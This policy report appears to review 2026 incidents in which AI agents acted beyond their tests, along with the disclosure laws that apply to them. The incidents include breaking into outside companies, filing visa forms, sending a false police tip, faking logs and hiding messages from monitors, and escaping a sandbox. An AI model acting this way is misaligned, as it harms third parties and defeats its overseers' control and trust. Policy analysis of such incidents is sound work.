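The dates in the table come mainly from the companies. OpenAI covers the Hugging Face breach in a technical report. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three intrusions, and Anthropic added a fourth in a September follow-up. The false police tip and the visa applications are among the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), though the visa dates come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The UK AISI gives the month of its test in *Investigating alignment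 failures in AISI's incident* (2026). MarketScale's *Frontier AI models are actively breaching systems during testing* is the source for Meta, and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) is the source for Google.

| Case | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When those affected heard from the company | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
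| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic, August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Three Claude models break into three organisations | April onwards | Anthropic, July 24 | July 27 for those it could reach | July 30 |
| Claude files 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, by early October | Early October | October 9 |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI, July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) |
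| Claude sends police a false tip | July 18 | Anthropic, by early October | Early October | October 9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 goes beyond a UK AISI exercise | July | UK AISI, by August 4 | Unclear | August 4 |
| A Meta model breaches a company's systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Early August |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September |

### How the Hugging Face breach came out

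Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It detected and contained the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later reported that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The intrusion did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

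OpenAI discovered the breach while investigating a July 19 alert about its internal research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When OpenAI called Hugging Face, the company said it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly the following day. It deserves some credit for that speed, but it could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI.

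In its first account, OpenAI said that its security team had found the activity but did not say when, according to Smith in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*. Paganini (2026) then reported in *Reuters* that the agent had operated for more than a week before OpenAI realised what had happened. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them, according to Smith.

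On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared OpenAI's account unfavorably with Hugging Face's.

OpenAI published a long, detailed technical report on August 26, 36 days after its first announcement. The report's dates support the main point of the Reuters story. The intrusion began on July 11, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents nine days later, on July 20.

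The technical report also revealed that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, staff investigated an alert, traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over an internal software store, so they shut it down and told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by July 8.

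Agents had also used leaked credentials to create material on Hugging Face's site in May, in what OpenAI considers an unrelated episode. The public learned of the events of May only in August. OpenAI staff first described some of the lead-up at Black Hat, a security conference (Fortune, 2026), and the rest came from the technical report. A rule covering near misses might have made the warnings public sooner, but only if the right people had recognised them. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication with one another.

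### How Anthropic's account changed

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic, the search began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. In one, a malicious software package ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations on July 27 but reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything. The intrusions might never have come to light if Anthropic had kept quiet, which makes this the best example in the record of a company publishing damaging facts it could have hidden.

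On September 9, Anthropic published a longer analysis that corrected the July account in several ways:

- The July search of about 141,000 test records had missed some in which the model also had internet access. One of those contained the fourth incident, from January.
- In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it wrote that it should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed.
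- In July, it took comfort from the fact that its newest model stopped once it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that test from various points, the model carried on attacking most of the time, so the stop may have been luck.
- The July account of the most serious case mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of data. The September version adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

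All of these corrections made the incidents look worse. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, and it blames some of the errors on its wish to disclose quickly, which is plausible for a report published a week after the search began. But a company that writes the first account of its own incident will be inclined to accept the explanation that makes it look better. Most readers will also remember the first account, since far fewer people read a long follow-up six weeks later.

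After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Outsiders can't check that from the published summary, but Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, broad access to the records and permission to interview staff. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, to assess how its models behaved, and said the two would publish their own report. Both companies chose their own investigators, but an independent report on the same records should still be much better than none.

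### Visa forms and a false tip

In September, Anthropic searched for cases as severe as the break-ins. On October 9, it published a batch of cases that it considered much less severe and described as having minimal real-world effect. It had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a police website. The Philadelphia police marked it as spam and never passed it on to investigators, according to Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Anthropic*. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic published the case 83 days after July 18, the date on the tip. During that time, the company published two accounts of other incidents.

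The delay was even longer for the first visa application. Claude filed it with the State Department in May, and Anthropic notified officials in early October, EconoTimes reports. Officials had not processed any of the 20 applications when Anthropic's reviewers found them. Nineteen date from August, the month after Anthropic announced that its models were reaching real systems during tests. Anthropic's July search had covered only cybersecurity tests.

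Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details of each case from its October report, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but the redactions leave readers with little besides the company's word that the impact was minimal. The police case is easier to judge only because the police spoke to the press.

### When someone else publishes first

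In the UK AISI case, the government institute that ran the test made the incident public in a report on August 4. Anthropic released its own assessment 80 days later, on October 23, alongside a second report from the institute. The first report was also embarrassing for the institute, because leaving internet access on had been its standard practice, which it has since ended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this case from the company's July incidents, in which internet access was a mistake.

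The institute found unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of one model with an open internet connection. In its July review, Anthropic counted only break-ins, and found them in 6 of 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500) of several models that might or might not have been able to get online. The first rate is roughly 5,000 times the second. Because the counts and test conditions differed, this does not mean that the institute's test was 5,000 times better at catching bad behaviour, or that Anthropic hid anything. Incident rates, like attack success rates, need an explanation of what was counted and under what conditions.

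### Tens of thousands of unpublished incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Mills's unnamed sources described them as cases in which a model, in tests or in the real world, took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many of the incidents had not become public.

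The number is hard to interpret. It includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and in some of the runs the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. Mills also notes that the companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If a developer made a million runs and someone could object to a step in 2% of them, it would have 20,000 incidents, possibly none of which harmed anyone.

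The Claude Opus 5.5 system card reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of certain runs. Anthropic stressed that the tasks in those runs were impossible to complete without escaping. The public can learn much more from a rate published with its conditions than from a leaked total.

Some of the incidents that came out that month were serious. Mills lists 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents had leaked online, a breach of an Australian government website, and attempts to hack other sites, including US government sites. Some of this information came from OpenAI and some from outside researchers and the press. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's review had been slower than it would have liked.

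Each company currently decides which of its thousands of odd events deserve a public report. An industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has drafted a common reporting threshold, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would report an incident if an AI system got into someone else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected a problem. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". The draft would cover the break-ins in the table, but it is much less clear whether it would cover the police tip or the visa applications, since the agent in those cases filled in forms that anyone can use.

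Disclosure is no longer entirely voluntary for companies. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires it.

All four developers in the table train their own leading models. The table includes no firms that build agents on other companies' models, such as HubSpot. These firms may have had no incidents, or they may never have searched their records as Anthropic did.

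None of the cases in the table began with prompt injection, even though that is the attack agent developers worry about most. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of their 30 agents, and prompt injection featured prominently among them. One likely reason for the difference is that a developer has complete records of its own tests and knows what the agent was supposed to do in each one, but doesn't know this about a customer's work. If a hidden instruction diverts the building firm's payment, the developer's records will show only that the agent was asked to pay some invoices and paid them.

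## What current rules require developers to publish or report

If a hidden instruction costs the building firm $40,000, none of the main AI laws in the United States or the EU requires the agent's developer to tell the public or to publish how it tested for such attacks. These laws mostly apply to companies that train the largest models and focus mainly on catastrophic risks, but they do impose some real duties. California's law has been in force since January 2026, so there is a record to judge it by.

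### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier developers", which it defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

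A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to serious incidents. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, so the framework is more binding than the voluntary ones that Staufer and colleagues found.

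A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report, which can be a system card, summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can comply without saying how many attacks were attempted, where they came from or which safeguards were in use. Frontier developers with less revenue need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

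Two other kinds of document go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain either through a records request:

- **Internal use.** Large developers summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.
- **Critical safety incidents.** All frontier developers must report these within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

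An incident report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The office can pass reports to lawmakers, the governor and federal agencies, and from 2027 it must send the legislature and governor an anonymised annual summary. CalMatters (2025) reported that even lawmakers may get versions that omit what companies call trade secrets.

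Developers may redact what is necessary from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not provide for routine outside checks of the redactions.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that failed to report an incident would face no fine under it.

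### Does SB 53 cover the fraudulent invoice?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as theft.

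The fraudulent invoice fits the last of these fairly well, since theft includes theft by false pretence and nobody was watching when the agent paid. But a single incident would have to include more than 25,000 losses of $40,000 to exceed $1 billion, so ordinary prompt injection is too small to meet the definition. A mass attack might meet it if an agent had millions of users and one hidden instruction could reach many of them at once. The law doesn't define "single incident", so a developer could argue that a fraudster's campaign against 30,000 firms was 30,000 incidents.

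The law may not even apply to the firm that built the payments agent. If the firm rents a model and adds scaffolding, it has not trained a frontier model, however many customers it has. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, runs on an OpenAI model, so it would not make HubSpot a frontier developer. Fine-tuning complicates this slightly, because a model's computing total includes both the original training and later modifications. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a company that lightly adjusts someone else's model is probably not covered.

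SB 53 covers OpenAI and requires it to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. If OpenAI gives an existing agent a digital wallet, the model is unchanged and the law doesn't clearly require a new report, even though the wallet might matter more to a bookkeeper than the next model.

### What lawmakers took out

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. According to a September 2025 staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers changed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening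 to tech industry lobbying.

For agents, the most important changes concerned internal use and incidents without harm. An earlier version would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they used internally, but under the final law they send confidential summaries to the state instead. Since most of the break-ins of 2026 happened during developers' own tests, the published assessments might have been among the most informative documents developers produced under the law.

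Lawmakers also limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. Four categories remain in the final law:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
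- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last category can apply before anyone is hurt.

Defenders of the narrower law can reply that it was enacted, whereas Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the broader SB 1047 in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

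### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is plausible for the three categories that require harm, since there is no sign that the breach injured anyone or did catastrophic damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

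The deception category may well have applied. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring. Whether it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" is debatable, but hundreds of agents had just carried out a cyberattack that nobody at OpenAI was supervising.

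METR published its findings in late August, after Snow spoke. OpenAI may therefore have had to file a report with the state under the deception category, even if Snow was right about the other categories. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

### Enforcement so far

By early December, California had announced no penalties under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

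The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, first accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February, over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reported that by September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had published results under an older internal framework, which the Midas Project said does not assess loss of control.

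If the watchdog has the facts right, this looks like a fairly clear failure to follow a published commitment, though a court might accept that OpenAI did equivalent work under another name. The case also shows that SB 53 gives companies an awkward incentive to promise less, because they write most of the rules they can be fined for breaking.

The state's main action against OpenAI relies on older laws. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over the Hugging Face attack. Its title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored warning signs. The state seeks court orders and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*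 (2026).

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta learned the larger number through an investigation that included a subpoena served in September, and he accuses OpenAI of responding mostly with public material and redacted messages. If every loss of control had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to give the state basic facts about each one within 15 days of discovering it.

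### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to the privacy association IAPP. An amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. It also defined large developers by revenue, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as narrowing the law's scope.

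The result is close to California's law. Large developers must publish frameworks and transparency reports, and incident reports must include the same four items. The law gives private parties no right to sue, as the insurance publisher IRMI explains, so the building firm could not use it to recover its money.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may matter more than the deadline in the long run, because it could specify what a useful report contains without waiting for the legislature. However, it could not classify a $40,000 fraud as a catastrophic risk.

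Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state requirement of this kind. Auditors with access to internal records could discover that a company ignored its own framework, which readers usually can't tell from published summaries. But if the audits follow frameworks about catastrophic risk, they also won't cover hidden text in invoices.

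### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document much more than the state laws do, but most of the documents go to officials. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider of such a model must publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also keep technical documentation, including its evaluation methods and results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request.

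Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must carry out adversarial testing (attacking the model to find weaknesses) and describe their methods in the technical documentation. They must also protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU therefore already requires some documentation of testing procedures, but that documentation is intended for the AI Office.

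The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter commits them to sending the AI Office a framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken their safeguards. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. The deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is five days, which might have applied to an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

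The Code lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. "Manipulation" here means an AI system influencing people, so it does not cover an email that manipulates an agent. A provider's adversarial testing could still include ordinary prompt injection, but the Code does not require the provider to publish a success rate for it.

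A firm that builds an agent on another company's model usually has no duties as a model provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes on these duties if it modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, and adding tools and instructions uses far less. The firm is entitled to documentation from the model's provider, which would help the payments agent's developer but not the bookkeeper. The Act has separate security requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness, but it does not list agents that pay invoices as high-risk.

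| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Published | Framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The same | Summary of training content; under the Code, safety summaries where necessary |
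| For officials | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports | Technical documentation, full frameworks and model reports, incident reports |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information, effectiveness of safeguards |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
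| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The federal position

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour. In September, Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explained that a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to make it public. Other laws apply only if the incident also causes a particular kind of harm:

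- **Securities law.** A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. One customer's $40,000 would almost never be material to a large developer, and a private startup is outside the rule.
- **Data breach law.** All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. A diverted payment need not expose any.
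- **Consumer law.** The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include false claims about safeguards or the concealment of known weaknesses.

Consumer law is probably the most useful of these for ordinary prompt injection, because it covers harms short of catastrophe and applies whether or not a firm trained its own model. States have similar powers. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging among other things that the company falsely assured users that its product was safe. But a deception case is easiest to bring when a company has made a specific claim that regulators can test, such as "99% resistant to prompt injection", so a developer that publishes nothing is harder to pursue.

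The White House went further in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, which it described as a national security obligation (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Large developers that want government contracts and goodwill will probably comply anyway, but a small agent developer might reasonably wonder what counts as an incident and what would happen if it didn't report one. Incidents disclosed to the task force would not necessarily be made public.

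Federal testing remains voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2, the White House finalised a framework for testing advanced models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). These tests measure whether a model can attack other systems. A model that is bad at hacking could therefore look safe on them even if it obeys every instruction hidden in an email.

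Congress is considering stronger measures. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another would establish a duty of care and let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions. As Merken and Scarcella describe them, the information from both bills would go mainly to the government.

### Who wants more, and who wants less

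CAISI's early 2026 consultation on agent security is the best guide to what industry wants for agents in particular. Wallsten and Lam report that trade associations, including BSA, TechNet, USTelecom and the Consumer Technology Association, asked for voluntary, risk-based guidance. The most common position in the whole consultation, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to agents.

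Among other respondents, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network proposed a public database of AI weaknesses, modelled on the existing one for flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that the government's definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that has permission to be in a system and causes harm there. A reporting rule that used those definitions would miss the payments agent case, since nobody broke into the firm's bank account.

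Riggs and colleagues highlight three roles for government in their official summary: guidance, information-sharing and standards. This is weak evidence against a publication requirement, because CAISI asked mainly about security practice and companies wrote many of the replies.

Developers might also have less freedom to ignore voluntary guidance than the trade associations hope. Wallsten and Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and federal buyers and insurers to adopt it. If that happened, an agent developer might have to show its test results to an insurer, though still not to the public.

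Some of the largest developers now support stronger rules. Anthropic backed SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI was more hostile, and in an August 2025 letter it asked readers to imagine the Space Race if California had burdened its aerospace industry with rules that slowed innovation. A year later, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wanted SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Making the request publicly makes its new position more credible, but a company facing an investigation also has an obvious reason to sound cooperative.

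California is moving in that direction. In September, Newsom signed a law that creates state-approved independent auditors, though developers don't have to use them. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, told agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting, among other things, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Wolffe (2026) reported in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that in early December Newsom was planning another order to help agencies implement new AI rules faster. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been, but expects the bill's technical problems to need fixing.

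*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, takes a middle position. It defends SB 53's basic arrangement, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them while public bodies verify their claims. It recommends that California build up independent evaluation and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. The writing group had close ties to both sides of this arrangement. One member has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the office that receives California's incident reports. For incidents, the report prioritizes reporting to government, which would have helped Bonta but would leave a business buyer with little more to compare.

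Any wider publication duty is also likely to face a legal challenge. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A developer could make the same argument about its attack library or the design of its safeguards. The argument would be much weaker against a rule that required developers to publish only the number of attempts, the test conditions and the results.

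## What clinical trial registers show about selective publication

Current laws leave agent developers largely free to run several security tests and publish only the ones that went well. Drug companies had similar freedom for decades, and researchers have measured the results. Medical journals and governments responded by requiring researchers to register their studies publicly in advance. Medicine now has about twenty years of evidence on how well disclosure rules work when the people bound by them have reasons to leave things out.

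### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

To measure selective publication, researchers have to find unpublished studies. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, found them in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. A company must register every trial it intends to use to support an application to sell a drug, and must specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then report the results using those methods and submit the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis. A company therefore cannot easily hide a failed trial from the FDA.

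Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article on each trial. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, meaning roughly that the drug beat a placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance, and the other 36 negative or questionable. The researchers found articles on 51 of the trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) seemed positive as published.

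Unpublished trials account for about half of that gap. Of the 36 disappointing trials, 22 were never published in a journal, compared with one of the 38 positive ones. If every published article had been accurate, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. The rest of the gap comes from 11 articles that, in the researchers' opinion, presented a disappointing trial as a success. The remaining three disappointing trials were published as disappointing.

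The omissions also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the typical spread of patients' scores. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. The antidepressants still beat placebo on the full data, but a patient with mild depression who was weighing a modest benefit against side effects had an inflated estimate of the benefit.

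Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld negative results or journals had rejected them. The FDA's reviewers had the full results all along, while most doctors learned about the drugs from journals. For eight of the 12 drugs, the researchers had to rely on paper copies of the FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests.

### Three ways to lose a bad result

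The simplest way is not to publish. A reader of the journals has no sign that anything is missing.

A second way is to switch outcomes. A trial usually measures many things, such as scores on several depression scales at several dates, and its plan names one or two as the primary outcome, the result used to judge whether the drug worked. In all 11 of the misleading antidepressant articles, the planned primary outcome had not reached statistical significance, and a different, favourable result was presented as if it were the main one. Nine of the articles left out the planned result, and the other two reported it less prominently.

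Switching is misleading even if every number in the article is correct, because a trial with many outcomes will often produce a good one by luck. Under the usual threshold for significance, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any one outcome. If a trial measures ten outcomes that are independent of one another, the chance that at least one looks beneficial is

1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

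Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated, which lowers the chance that at least one will look favorable by luck. But researchers who can choose their outcome after seeing the results still have a much higher chance of a false positive than the official 2.5%.

The third way is to keep the outcome but change the analysis or presentation. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that the FDA judged to have failed. The only article about them combined the two and departed from the planned method of handling patients who dropped out. The combined result was statistically significant, and the abstract featured it. The article didn't report the two separate failures until the fifth page of its results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the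 results using the planned method instead, the effect was small and could easily have been due to chance.

### How registration works against each of them

Suppose a company is about to test a new antidepressant.

1. Before the first patient joins, the company makes a dated public entry. It gives the drug, the number of patients, the expected completion date and the primary outcome, for example the change in score on a named depression scale after eight weeks. The register assigns the trial a number.
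2. The company can amend the entry later, but the old versions remain available.
3. The completion date passes, and then the deadline for results. If the company has posted nothing, anyone can see that a trial exists and that its results are overdue.
4. If the company publishes an article, a reader can look up the trial's number and compare the outcomes. An article that leads with anxiety scores, or with depression scores after four weeks, no longer matches the entry.
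5. The company posts results for each planned outcome in standard tables, whether or not a journal wants them, along with the full plan for the analysis. A reader can then check whether the article handled dropouts as planned.

Non-publication becomes visible at step 3 and outcome switching at step 4, but recasting is hard to detect without step 5. Doctors also need the posted results to work out how good a drug is. With only a register entry, they can see that one of four trials is missing but not what happened in it.

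A vague register entry still leaves room for selective reporting. If the company writes only "improvement in depression" and the trial uses three scales at four dates, the company could choose the best of twelve possible primary outcomes and still match its entry.

### The rules of 2005, 2007 and 2017

The United States opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, under a 1997 law that covered trials for serious or life-threatening diseases. Sponsors (the companies, universities and others that run trials) were slow to use it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of several leading journals, announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it in advance. The policy took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% over five months of that year.

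A sponsor that hopes to publish in a journal must register its trials before it knows the results, so it also has to register those that turn out badly. This is probably why a rule about journal articles revealed trials that never led to one, even though editors have no power over a sponsor that never wants to publish.

In 2007 the FDA Amendments Act made registration a legal requirement for most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices, apart from the earliest and smallest studies. It also required sponsors to post results, generally within a year of collecting the last data for the primary outcome. For years, though, it was unclear which trials the law covered. A sponsor that abandoned a drug after a failed trial did not clearly have to post anything, although one would most expect bad results from abandoned drugs.

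A federal rule that took effect in January 2017 extended the requirement to post trial results to products the FDA had never approved, and required sponsors to post each trial's protocol and statistical plan. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an online tracker from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, the law behind the rule effectively came into force only for trials due to report after January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed it.

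### GlaxoSmithKline's register and the rosiglitazone dispute

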